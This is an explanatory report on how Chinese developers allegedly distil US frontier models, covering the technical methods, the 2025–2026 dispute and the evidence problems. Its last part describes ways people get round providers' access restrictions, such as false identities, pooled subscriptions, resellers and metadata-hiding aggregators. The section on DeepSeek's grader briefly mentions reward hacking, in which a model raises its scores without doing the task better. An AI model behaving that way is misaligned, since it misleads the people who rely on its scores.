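# Distillation of frontier AI models across borders, and why it is hard to prove and punish

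## What distillation is and why it crosses borders easily

Distillation trains one AI model on the answers of another. In April 2025 researchers at Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, described in a paper how they had done this with two American models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They had the models generate training material in languages other than Chinese, refined and scored the responses, and trained smaller models in Alibaba's own Qwen family on the resulting text, which was what crossed the border.

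The example comes from *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a November 2026 Reuters review in The Straits Times of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. Reuters found that distillation had moved from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use in China. It also noted that distillation is not illegal and that developers in other countries do it too. Public debate often overlooks this and treats distillation itself as an offence.

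In distillation, one model, the student, learns from answers supplied by another, the teacher. The provider is the company that runs the teacher and sells access to it, usually through an API, the interface through which a customer's software sends queries and receives answers. Providers generally charge by the token, a fragment of text that is often a bit shorter than a word. One query and its answer make up an exchange. Many recent models also write out their working step by step before the final answer, and this reasoning trace is especially useful for training a student because it shows a method as well as a result. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can run the model, so OpenAI and Anthropic (the company behind the Claude models) keep the weights of their most capable models, called frontier models, to themselves. The developer of an open-weight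 model lets anyone download the weights, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with its R1.

Financial Express' *What is AI distillation* explains that a distiller needs neither the teacher model's weights nor its source code. According to Reuters, distillation can transfer selected skills to a smaller and cheaper system but does not reproduce everything a leading model can do, and the student model's developer still needs the computing power to train it.

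### Four channels

Buying a model's answers is one of at least four ways AI capability can move from one country to another, and governments considered the other three first.

| Channel | What moves | Who can see it move | Control built for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipped chips | Hardware | Manufacturers, carriers, customs officers | Export licences |
| Rented computing power | Training data one way, a trained model the other; the chips stay put | The data-centre operator | Since November 2026, a US permission requirement for some operators |
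| Stolen weights | A set of files | The victim, if it notices | Security measures; laws on trade secrets and computer intrusion |
| Purchased answers | Text | The provider, and any reseller (a middleman who sells on access) | The provider's terms and its refusal to sell in some countries |

American policy developed around chips. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an article that argues for sanctions, says the chip controls aim to preserve a lead in computing power. It cites a Federal Reserve analysis that puts the US share of the world's high-end AI computing capacity at about 74 per cent and China's at 14. Some chips still get through. A senior US official said in February 2026 that the government believed DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia processors. But a smuggled chip is a physical object with a seller, a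 carrier and a destination, any of which an investigator can try to trace.

Chinese developers can avoid importing chips by renting them abroad. A developer sends its training data to a data centre in, say, Southeast Asia, trains its model on the chips there and takes the finished model home. Some have physically carried the data there, according to Just Security. A US Commerce Department rule in force since 19 November 2026 targets this practice. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that the rule covers certain overseas data centres that remotely provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China, and that some existing operators must obtain permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. The rule lets regulators license the operators, who know their customers and can measure usage.

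Stealing a model's weights would transfer the most at once, because the thief would get the complete model instead of samples of its behaviour. Google's Threat Intelligence Group counted weights among the high-value targets for espionage in September 2026, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. The thief has to break in or get help from an insider, and laws that long predate frontier AI cover both. The main difficulty is detecting the theft, since copying a file leaves the original in place.

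The provider of a model handles every query, so it sees the answers going out more closely than any customs officer sees a chip shipment. Yet the controls designed for this channel are so far mostly the provider's own.

The four channels also serve different purposes, so closing one does not simply shift all activity to the others. Pretraining is the long first run that builds a model's basic abilities and takes a great deal of computing power; post-training then refines how the model performs particular tasks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Lin's outlet, VOA, that measures against distillation affect post-training, and so the updates between major releases, while limits on rented computing affect the pretraining runs behind flagship models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that extraction at scale itself requires advanced chips, so distillation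 strengthens the case for chip controls. This is plausible for training on the extracted outputs, but it is harder to see why collecting them would require such chips, because the teacher model runs on the provider's hardware. Anthropic, which has consistently supported chip controls and competes with the companies it accuses, gives no figure for this.

### Why an answer looks like any other sale

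To query a model, a program in Hangzhou, or on a rented server elsewhere, opens an encrypted connection to the provider's API and sends a few hundred words. The provider generates a reply, sends it back and charges for the tokens. The exchange involves no customs declaration. Network operators along the way can see encrypted traffic going to a large American company, but such traffic is common and they can't read it.

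The provider can read each prompt but may not learn much from it. Anthropic published an approximation of a prompt that it says it saw repeatedly in distillation campaigns. The prompt asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and deliver insights with complete and transparent reasoning, which any consultancy might also request. Anthropic says the purpose becomes visible only when variations of the prompt arrive tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. A buyer who spreads the queries widely, or mixes them with a reseller's ordinary traffic, makes the pattern harder to find.

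Timing makes things worse for the provider because the training it objects to happens later, on the buyer's machines. When the provider sells an answer, it cannot observe whether the buyer will read it, put it in a product or add it to a training set.

Developers can keep using a model's answers once they have saved them. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal is being able to pay for a difficult question once, keep the good examples and train a local system on them. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a small version of this in November 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples, which they used to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. A collection of that size fits on a memory stick, and the developer still has it if the provider closes the account.

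### Permitted and unauthorised distillation

Most distillation is uncontroversial. Anthropic says frontier developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones for customers. A provider can also license its models' answers for training, researchers study the method, and an open-weight model's licence may allow it. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from two US security agencies (the NSA and CISA) and the FBI, calls distillation a legitimate and useful technique before accusing six Chinese companies of abusing it. China's Commerce Ministry calls it a neutral technique used by developers around the world, including American ones, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the state newspaper Global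 Times. The two governments more or less agree about the method but disagree about what the companies did with it and whether that was wrong.

Distillation is unauthorised when it breaks the provider's terms of use or its rules on who may buy access. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's restrict the training of competing systems without its permission, according to The Straits Times. Anthropic also does not sell Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. The US agencies list several of Google's Gemini models among those distilled, and they say that the Chinese companies' routes to American models violated the providers' terms of use.

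A user can break one kind of rule without breaking the other. A French start-up that uses a properly registered account to train a rival to Claude breaks only the rule on use. Someone in Shanghai who buys Claude through a reseller to tidy up a spreadsheet breaks the rule on access but does not distil anything. A fake account or disguised location is often what a provider can document best, but it shows only that someone broke the access rule, not whether they used Claude to train a model.

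The written rules leave some cases unclear. On an ordinary reading, Qwen competes with GPT, so OpenAI's restriction would cover Alibaba's 2025 project unless an exception or a separate agreement allowed it. Alibaba did not answer Reuters's request for comment. US agencies list GPT-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot, another Chinese developer, used for distillation. OpenAI released that model's weights for anyone to download, so using it differs from getting round a block on Claude, which is on the same list. Chinese developers also seem unsure of the boundary. A person familiar with the discussions told Reuters that some have asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection for training begins.

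### The dispute since January 2025

- January 2025: DeepSeek released R1, with a reported training cost of roughly $6 million, and the White House's AI adviser David Sacks spoke of "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, as Just Security recounts.
- February 2026: OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had got round its access restrictions, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and Google reported similar attempts on Gemini.
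- 23 April 2026: Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, alleged coordinated foreign campaigns in a memo, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported.
- Late June 2026: Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest such campaign known, according to Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*.
- July 2026: US officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and listings on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties to which exports need a licence.
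- 8 September 2026: NSA, CISA and FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI.
- 9 September 2026: China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and promised countermeasures if Washington acted on them, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).
- 10 September 2026: Anthropic said it had disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reported.
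- Mid-October 2026: Washington had still put no company on the Entity List over distillation, according to a newsletter, Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*.
- 19 November 2026: the US rule on rented overseas computing took effect.
- 26 November 2026: Reuters reported that chip curbs and the crackdown on distillation threatened Chinese developers' release schedules, in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

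### What an accuser has to prove

An accusation of unauthorised distillation raises three separate questions: who sent the queries, whether the answers were used in training, and how much the resulting model gained. Evidence on one does not settle the others. Alibaba's 2025 paper is unusual because the researchers disclosed both the source of their training material and its use. In disputed cases, someone else has to establish those facts, usually with evidence from only one side.

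The provider is best placed to identify who sent the queries because it holds the logs, including network addresses, payment details and the technical data attached to each request. Anthropic says it used such records to trace the accounts in the DeepSeek case to specific researchers. Outsiders have only Anthropic's summary. An account name or address can also belong to an intermediary.

Use in training is harder to prove, because the student's developer holds the decisive records. A company may also buy answers for other reasons. The US agencies say that MiniMax both distilled Claude and used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own internal software work, and a log of queries could contain both. The agencies themselves are loose about this step when they list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1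 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, many months after R1 came out, so the claim as written cannot be right for the original R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of the DeepSeek models, but they do not say so there.

The gain is the most contested of the three. Just Security, which wants sanctions, concedes that it is hard to measure from outside how much any given campaign improves a model. A US official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Moonshot has credited the improvements in its Kimi K3 model to changes in architecture and denied that they came from distillation. A direct test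 would be to train the same model with and without the foreign model's answers, but only Moonshot could run that test for Kimi K3.

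## How training on another model's answers transfers capability

A developer that wants its model to solve harder mathematics problems can collect problems, buy a stronger model's worked solutions, discard the poor ones and train on the rest. It then tests its model, looks at what the model still gets wrong and repeats the process. Academic groups have published complete versions of this loop, identifying the teacher and student models and reporting the scores, so outsiders know far more about how distillation works than about any disputed campaign.

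### One pass through the loop

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) carried out distillation on a deliberately small scale. The teacher was Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, and the student was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters, or weights.

1. Choose the tasks. The team gathered 59,029 questions from 16 sources. Just over half were mathematics problems from one existing collection, and the rest ranged from physics olympiads to law school admission tests.
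2. Query the teacher. They sent every question to Gemini through its API and saved the reasoning trace along with the answer.
3. Filter. Removing failed calls and badly formatted items left 51,581 examples. The team then ran two Qwen models on the questions and dropped any that either could already solve, which left 24,496. From these they sampled across 50 subject areas, favouring long traces, to arrive at a final set of 1,000.
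4. Train the student. This took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours.
5. Test. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students, the score rose from 26.7 to 50.0 per cent. The exam has 30 problems, so the student went from 8 right to 15.
6. Repeat with a different selection. Picking 1,000 examples at random, or only the longest ones, gave much worse students. Training on all 59,000 gave little more than the chosen 1,000.

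Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, extended the sixth step to more than 1,000 controlled experiments, changing one part of the loop at a time. For each strategy, they generated 31,600 examples and trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on them.

Surprisingly, none of the methods they tried for removing wrong answers improved the student significantly, but choosing better questions did. The *s1* data are consistent with this, since an automatic grader judged only 53.6 per cent of the 1,000 solutions correct. Muennighoff and colleagues knowingly kept the wrong ones because they wanted the student to learn the reasoning process. A distiller therefore doesn't necessarily need an answer key, at least for mathematics of this kind.

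Guha and colleagues also found that asking the teacher the same question up to 16 times, and keeping all the answers, was an effective way to enlarge a dataset. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) separates a distiller's query budget (how many calls it can make) from its data budget (how many different prompts it has). Good new prompts are expensive to produce, while repeating an old one adds only the price of the call. A provider's count of exchanges may therefore overstate the number of different tasks involved.

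### From probabilities to text

The original method used more than answers. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, worked at Google on image and speech models, and they had full access to the teacher. A classifier first gives each possible answer $i$ a raw score $z_i$, called a logit, and then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

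$T$ is the temperature, normally 1. Raising it flattens the distribution, which makes small probabilities large enough to learn from. Hinton and colleagues wanted those probabilities because they show how the teacher generalises. For example, a good image classifier gives a photograph of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but a far bigger chance than of being a carrot, and the label "BMW" alone doesn't include this information.

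The student trains on two goals at once. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes the combined loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, as:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{teacher}}^{(T)} \,\|\, P_{\text{student}}^{(T)}\big) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(y, P_{\text{student}}^{(1)}\big)$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero when they match. The second term is the ordinary penalty for giving a low probability to the correct label $y$. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The training signal from the softened probabilities shrinks roughly as $1/T^2$, so the factor $T^2$ keeps it from becoming too weak at high temperatures.

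Hinton and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one, trained normally without regularisation, made 146. When the smaller network also had to match the large one's softened probabilities, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the examples used for distillation. After they corrected a single bias setting, the smaller network still recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the large network assigned to images of other digits.

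A language model repeatedly chooses the next token. With full access to the teacher, the student can match its whole distribution at every position in the text. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) points out that this requires the teacher's full next-token probabilities and a shared tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens). Proprietary models usually offer neither. According to Libon and colleagues, token probabilities were once widely available through APIs, but many providers have restricted them because of the risk of extraction.

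A distiller buying from such an API sees only the tokens the teacher happened to produce. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, explain what this does to the loss. The teacher's distribution collapses to a single point, with probability 1 on the observed token and 0 on everything else, and the divergence reduces to the negative logarithm of the student's probability for that token. Added up over $N$ prompts $x_i$ and every token $y_{i,t}$ of the teacher's answers, the loss becomes:

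$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta\big(y_{i,t} \mid x_i,\, y_{i,<t}\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $\theta$ its weights. The sum covers only the response because the student is learning to answer prompts, not write them. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the same procedure developers use on answers written by people. *SODA* (2026) describes it as the dominant approach to distilling proprietary models such as GPT-5 or Claude.

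An API that returns only text hides the probabilities the teacher gave to other possible answers. Suppose the teacher is asked for the capital of Australia and gives "Canberra" a probability of 90 per cent and "Sydney" 6 per cent, and the API returns "Canberra". If the student gave that token 50 per cent, its loss there is 0.69, and training pushes the probability up; at 90 per cent the loss is 0.11. The student's developer never learns that "Sydney" came second. Asking the same question many times would gradually reveal the probabilities, because the varied answers reflect them, but the developer would have to pay for many queries to estimate probabilities that a single response could have included.

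### Final answers and reasoning traces

Final answers are the simplest training data to get from a teacher model. They teach the student what a good response to a given kind of request looks like, and a few thousand can be enough when the task is narrow. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) trained its students on 4,000 teacher responses, adjusting only a small set of weights added to a frozen base model.

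With a reasoning trace the loss is the same, but it now covers every intermediate step, so the student practises breaking a problem down and checking its work. Muennighoff and colleagues compared their student with others of the same size:

| Student (32 billion parameters) | Reasoning examples | Teacher | Student's score, AIME 2024 | Teacher's own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, before distillation | 0 | – | 26.7% | – |
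| s1 | 1,000 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| Sky-T1 | 17,000 | QwQ-32B-Preview (Alibaba) | 43.3% | 50.0% |
| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 | DeepSeek-R1 | 63.3% | 79.8% |
| R1-distill | 800,000 | DeepSeek-R1 | 72.6% | 79.8% |

All four students scored within about 17 points of their teachers on this exam. The s1 student reached 56.7 per cent when the team also made it keep working past the point where it would have stopped, which needs no further data from the teacher.

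These scores are somewhat uncertain because the exam has only 30 problems. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) tested a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters on the same exam under different random seeds, and the model's scores ranged from 18.3 to 36.7 per cent. The gap between Sky-T1 and Bespoke-32B is not much bigger than that range. The gain in *s1* is easier to believe because the student also improved on a 500-problem mathematics test, from 84.0 to 92.6 per cent.

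Smaller students seem to need far more examples. Guha and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter models scored 12.7 per cent on the 2025 AIME with 17,000 examples, 25.3 per cent with 114,000 and 38.7 per cent with about a million. The next version reached 53.3 per cent with 1.2 million. Since the dataset had hardly grown, most of that gain probably came from better questions and a new teacher, QwQ-32B, which produced better students than DeepSeek-R1 despite scoring lower on the target tests.

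Traces are valuable enough that some providers now show only summaries of them.

### The teacher as grader

During training, the student model always continues text that the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. Van Duijn and colleagues note that this mismatch, known as exposure bias, compounds over long tasks.

Grading avoids the problem by having the student make the attempts. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task several times, receives a score for each attempt and becomes more likely to produce the kind that scored well. DeepSeek's method, set out in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), takes 16 answers to each question and compares every answer's reward $r_i$ with the rest of its group:

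$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

If four of the 16 answers are right and get a reward of 1 while the others get 0, each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, so the student can find methods that no teacher has shown it.

For mathematics and code, a program can often supply the reward by checking the result or running tests. DeepSeek reports that its R1-Zero model rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent on the 2024 AIME with rule-based rewards alone, which would mean such tasks don't need a grading model. A grading model matters more for work that no program can mark, such as essays or advice.

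DeepSeek had its own model, DeepSeek-V3, compare pairs of answers, judging each pair four times with the order shuffled, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. Those pairs alone took 264,000 judgements. DeepSeek then trained a separate reward model on these pairs, which could score new answers without further calls to V3. A distiller could instead pay for a foreign model's judgements. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek did this by giving Claude grading tasks with a marking scheme.

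R1-Zero scored 53.6 on ArenaHard, a test of general helpfulness, and the finished R1 scored 92.3, while their AIME scores differ by only two points. It is hard to tell how much of the ArenaHard gain came from the reward model, because R1 also went through extra rounds of fine-tuning. DeepSeek used the preference reward only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps because longer use risked reward hacking, in which a model learns to get higher scores from the grader without doing the task better.

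A developer who can see the teacher's probabilities can use them to score every token the student writes, which gives much more detailed feedback than one score per answer. Researchers are looking for substitutes that need only the teacher's text. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) trains another model, the discriminator, to compare the teacher's answers with the student's, and uses its output as feedback. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also builds feedback from a set of teacher responses and applies it to the student's current attempts. Both methods train the student on its own text even though the developer can buy only the teacher's answers.

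### Tasks and agent sessions

Reinforcement learning needs many tasks, and a teacher model can write those too. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a recipe in which one model invents a set of tools, a user's request, such as whether it will rain in Leiden this weekend, and a correct answer. A second model carries out the request by calling a forecasting tool and reading the result. A verifier checks that the call was well formed and that the reply fits the forecast, and discards the session if either check fails. Anthropic says that some distillers wanted tens of thousands of unique tasks for reinforcement learning. Such tasks stay useful longer than a set of answers, since a student model can attempt the same task again after each round of training.

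A session in which a model works through a task with tools is also training material. It shows the student model when to open a file, how to read an error message and what to do after a failed attempt.

In *SWE-Next*, Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on programming. They took their tasks from real code changes, keeping the 2,308 of 102,582 candidates in which the change made at least one failing test pass and broke nothing. Two teacher models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, then worked on a subset of these tasks. Of 8,454 sessions, the team kept 3,693 that ended in success, including some in which the teacher first failed a test and then repaired its code. They tested the students trained on these sessions on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems in which the student's fix must pass hidden checks. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model went from solving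 1.8 per cent of the problems to 17.4 per cent, and a 14-billion-parameter one from 4.0 to 30.0 per cent.

These are large gains from a small dataset, but the students remained well behind Claude Sonnet 4.5, which *Context as a Tool* (2025) lists at 77.2 per cent. In the same comparison, a 32-billion-parameter student from *SWE-smith* (2025), which selected sessions by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o in a similar way, scored 40.2 per cent. The best student of that size, also trained on filtered sessions, scored 57.6 per cent.

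Liang and colleagues also allowed up to 40 steps in each session. If every step is a separate call to the teacher, their 8,454 sessions, which yielded fewer than 4,000 training examples, could have taken up to about 338,000 exchanges. Someone reading a provider's figures needs to know whether it counted sessions or exchanges.

### What does not transfer

In 2023 the case for distillation looked weaker. Several groups had trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that they nearly matched it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by training models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Human raters judged about 70 per cent of the outputs equal to ChatGPT's or better, but these models showed almost no improvement, and sometimes a decline, on tests of factual knowledge,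 coding and problem solving. The models had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and raters without specialist knowledge had missed the errors.

In the same study, however, the student improved sharply on one factual test and came close to ChatGPT after the team trained it on about 6,000 generated questions and answers resembling that test. A much larger set of broad conversation data had not improved its score. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that it is feasible to copy one skill but not everything, and that a better base model helps far more than extra imitation data.

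Later work overturned part of this. Students trained on reasoning traces or agent sessions do better on tests where an answer is right or wrong, which imitation of style can't explain. The 2025 students started from stronger base models, and their training data showed the working as well as the result. This is consistent with the 2023 finding about base models. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct already scored 84 per cent on the 500-problem test, and a thousand examples could hardly have taught it mathematics. They more likely taught it to apply what it knew by working at greater length and checking more.

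The finding that students improve mainly on what their training data covers has held up better. The *s1* and *OpenThoughts* students trained on mathematics, code and science, and mostly improved in those subjects. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of specialist knowledge, the best *OpenThoughts* student scored 10.2 per cent, and none of the similar-sized models in the comparison reached 13 per cent. Hinton's student could recognise a digit it had never seen because it had the teacher's probabilities for images of the other digits. A student that sees only the teacher's text gets much less help with questions outside its training data.

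A stronger teacher can be worse for a small student. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a "small model learnability gap", in which small students often learn more from a modest teacher's short reasoning than from a frontier model's long chains. According to *Teaching Agents in their Own Style*, a related reason is that the teacher's text mixes its decisions, such as which button to click, with its phrasing and tone, so a small student has to learn both at once. Van Duijn and colleagues also warn that students inherit their teacher's errors, and that a teacher may have memorised public tests and reproduce them in the training data, which raises the student's scores without improving its ability.

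### A worked example with 13 million exchanges

Anthropic attributes more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax. It has not published their length, cost, or the kind of student model they trained, so the figures below show only the scale of such an operation.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges | 13 million | Anthropic's count |
| Output per exchange | 1,500 tokens | Assumed |
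| Total output | 19.5 billion tokens | Calculated |
| Price per million output tokens | 15 to 25 dollars | Assumed |
| Cost of the output | About 290,000 to 490,000 dollars | Calculated |
| Active parameters in the student | 32 billion | Assumed |
| Operations to train on the output once | About 3.7 × 10²¹ | 6 × parameters × tokens |
| Text for pretraining the same student | 15 trillion tokens | Assumed |
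| Operations for pretraining | About 2.9 × 10²⁴ | 6 × parameters × tokens |

Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token, which in some designs are only a fraction of the total. Six operations per parameter per token is a standard approximation for training. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 1,000 chips would process the distilled text in under three hours, while pretraining would take them about 83 days.

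The bill is the least certain part of the estimate because it leaves out input tokens, which add up when an agent resends much of its earlier work at every step. If each exchange averaged 20,000 input tokens, at an assumed 3 to 5 dollars per million, they would add roughly 780,000 to 1.3 million dollars before any discount. The total would still be small for a company that trains large models.

The computing estimate is more robust for plain fine-tuning, where four passes over the data would still take only about half of one per cent of the pretraining total. It does not apply to reinforcement learning, because the student has to generate the attempts itself. DeepSeek's R1-Zero run trained for 10,400 steps with 512 answers per step, or about 5.3 million answers, many of them long. A developer that buys tasks or grades from a teacher still has to supply the computing power for the attempts.

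In this example, pretraining uses about 770 times as much text as the distillation. Gudibande and colleagues thought it unreasonable to expect imitation data a thousand times smaller than the pretraining text to make up for a weak base model. The later successes all started with a pretrained model. Muennighoff and colleagues needed only seven chip-hours because Alibaba had already pretrained the model and released its weights. Distillation does not replace pretraining, so a developer without a capable base model of its own has to download someone else's before the teacher's answers can help much.

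## How developers in restricted countries reach the models, and the campaigns reported

Providers of frontier models don't sell access in some countries. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI does not offer direct access to its API in China, Russia or Iran. Developers in these countries can still get answers to train on by opening accounts under false identities, sharing subscriptions, buying from middlemen or, with some providers, signing up lawfully through a foreign subsidiary.

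The NSA, CISA and FBI say that the Chinese companies they accuse used several routes at once so that no single provider would notice the whole campaign. The agencies say the companies' systems automatically switched to another route when a provider blocked one.

### False identities and shared subscriptions

Some customers open an account under a false name or from a disguised location. The provider sees the registration details, the payment, the network address and every prompt, but not who is using the account or who employs them. It can look for resemblances between accounts, and SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies describe groups of accounts with similar registration and payment details. Anthropic says that people setting up fraudulent accounts most often exploited its arrangements for education,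 security research and start-ups, and that it has since tightened its checks there.

A single account used for distillation may look ordinary. In February 2026 Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of roughly 700 per account. A programmer who uses Claude every day could plausibly reach that number within weeks. The exchanges were probably spread unevenly across the accounts, but Anthropic gave only the totals.

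Providers also sell monthly subscriptions, which give one person a generous usage allowance for a fixed price. The agencies say that Chinese companies saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them across teams of developers. According to SecureWorld, they single out StepFun, saying it gave its staff access through pools of accounts and spread the work among them. The provider can't see how many people or programs share a login, though the account may be active day and night, which Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists as a warning sign.

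### Resellers

The US agencies call Chinese resellers "transfer stations", a direct translation of the Chinese term. A customer sends a query to the station, which forwards it from its own account and passes back the answer. Community directories rank the prominent stations by current price and uptime, while smaller stations come and go, according to ChinaTalk's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens*.

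Many stations charge a fraction of the official price. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes several ways this could be profitable. A reseller may open accounts with stolen or fraudulent credit cards, answer a request for an expensive model with a cheaper one, or record its customers' exchanges and sell the logs as training data.

A provider that traces an account to a reseller can read the queries, but only the reseller knows which customer sent each one. Anthropic says one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation queries with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

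The trade in logs makes this even harder. A developer could buy exchanges that other people had paid for and train on them without querying the model. The provider would see genuine users asking genuine questions, and nothing in its records would point to the developer. It is unclear how common this is, but China's Ministry of State Security also warned about transfer stations reselling users' data, in a notice of 8 June 2026 that the China newsletter Sinocism published in translation.

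The ministry was concerned about the security of Chinese users' data, not the interests of American providers. Still, the stations' legal position is weak in China too. ChinaTalk explains that Chinese rules forbid AI services that have not registered and passed a security assessment, and compares the stations to VPN services, which are also technically forbidden.

### An audit of unofficial resale services

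Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, carried out what they describe as the first systematic audit of these services, which they call shadow APIs. They included a service only if it sold access through its own credentials, bypassed the official provider's regional limits and did not disclose where it sent requests. This excluded lawful aggregators and cloud platforms.

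They started with 2,113 papers with published code from two 2024 AI conferences. Of the 92 projects that used language models through an API, 21 used at least one shadow API. The team then searched GitHub, a site for sharing code, for other projects that used the same web addresses. They collected any new addresses from those projects and repeated the search until they found no more.

The team identified 17 services, which researchers had used in 187 papers. Peer-reviewed conferences or journals had accepted 116 of those papers. Most of the researchers worked at institutions in places with restricted access, such as China. Individuals who gave no verifiable identity ran 15 of the services, and only one service had a valid company registration in China. Four of the services had closed by the time the team wrote up its results.

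The team tested three popular services in detail, checking eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on each, for a total of 24 combinations. One check was a fingerprint test, which sends a model specially written questions and compares its replies with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 failed, and another three differed substantially from the official version. The team also used MedQA, a set of medical examination questions. Google's Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.82 per cent correctly through the official API, but the models that the three services sold under that name answered only about 37 per cent correctly.

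A failed fingerprint test does not prove fraud, because the method is probabilistic. Zhang and colleagues treat a failure as evidence of substitution only when the fingerprint matches a specific other model. They do not extend the failure rate to the 14 services they did not test, and a reseller that passes one day could change models the next.

A company that buys training data this way may pay for GPT-5's answers and receive those of a much weaker model. The US agencies say the Chinese companies ran elaborate quality checks to find out whether providers were tampering with the answers. The same checks would presumably help catch a dishonest reseller.

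The audit also suggests that not all reseller traffic is distillation. The customers it found were researchers, many of whom could not buy access officially, and Zhang and colleagues do not consider using a shadow API misconduct in itself. However, their search could find only people who publish their code, so it provides little evidence about what AI companies buy.

### Aggregators and cloud platforms

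An aggregator offers models from many providers through one interface. OpenRouter, a well-known example, charges standard rates under open agreements, and ChinaTalk contrasts it with the transfer stations. The provider still receives the query but knows only what the aggregator passes on about the customer. The US agencies say the accused companies used third-party aggregators that automatically obscure users' metadata, the technical information attached to a request.

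Customers can also reach some frontier models through a cloud company's platform. The cloud company then typically holds the registration and billing records, so the model's provider has less information about the customer. Anthropic says the proxy networks spread their accounts across its API and third-party cloud platforms.

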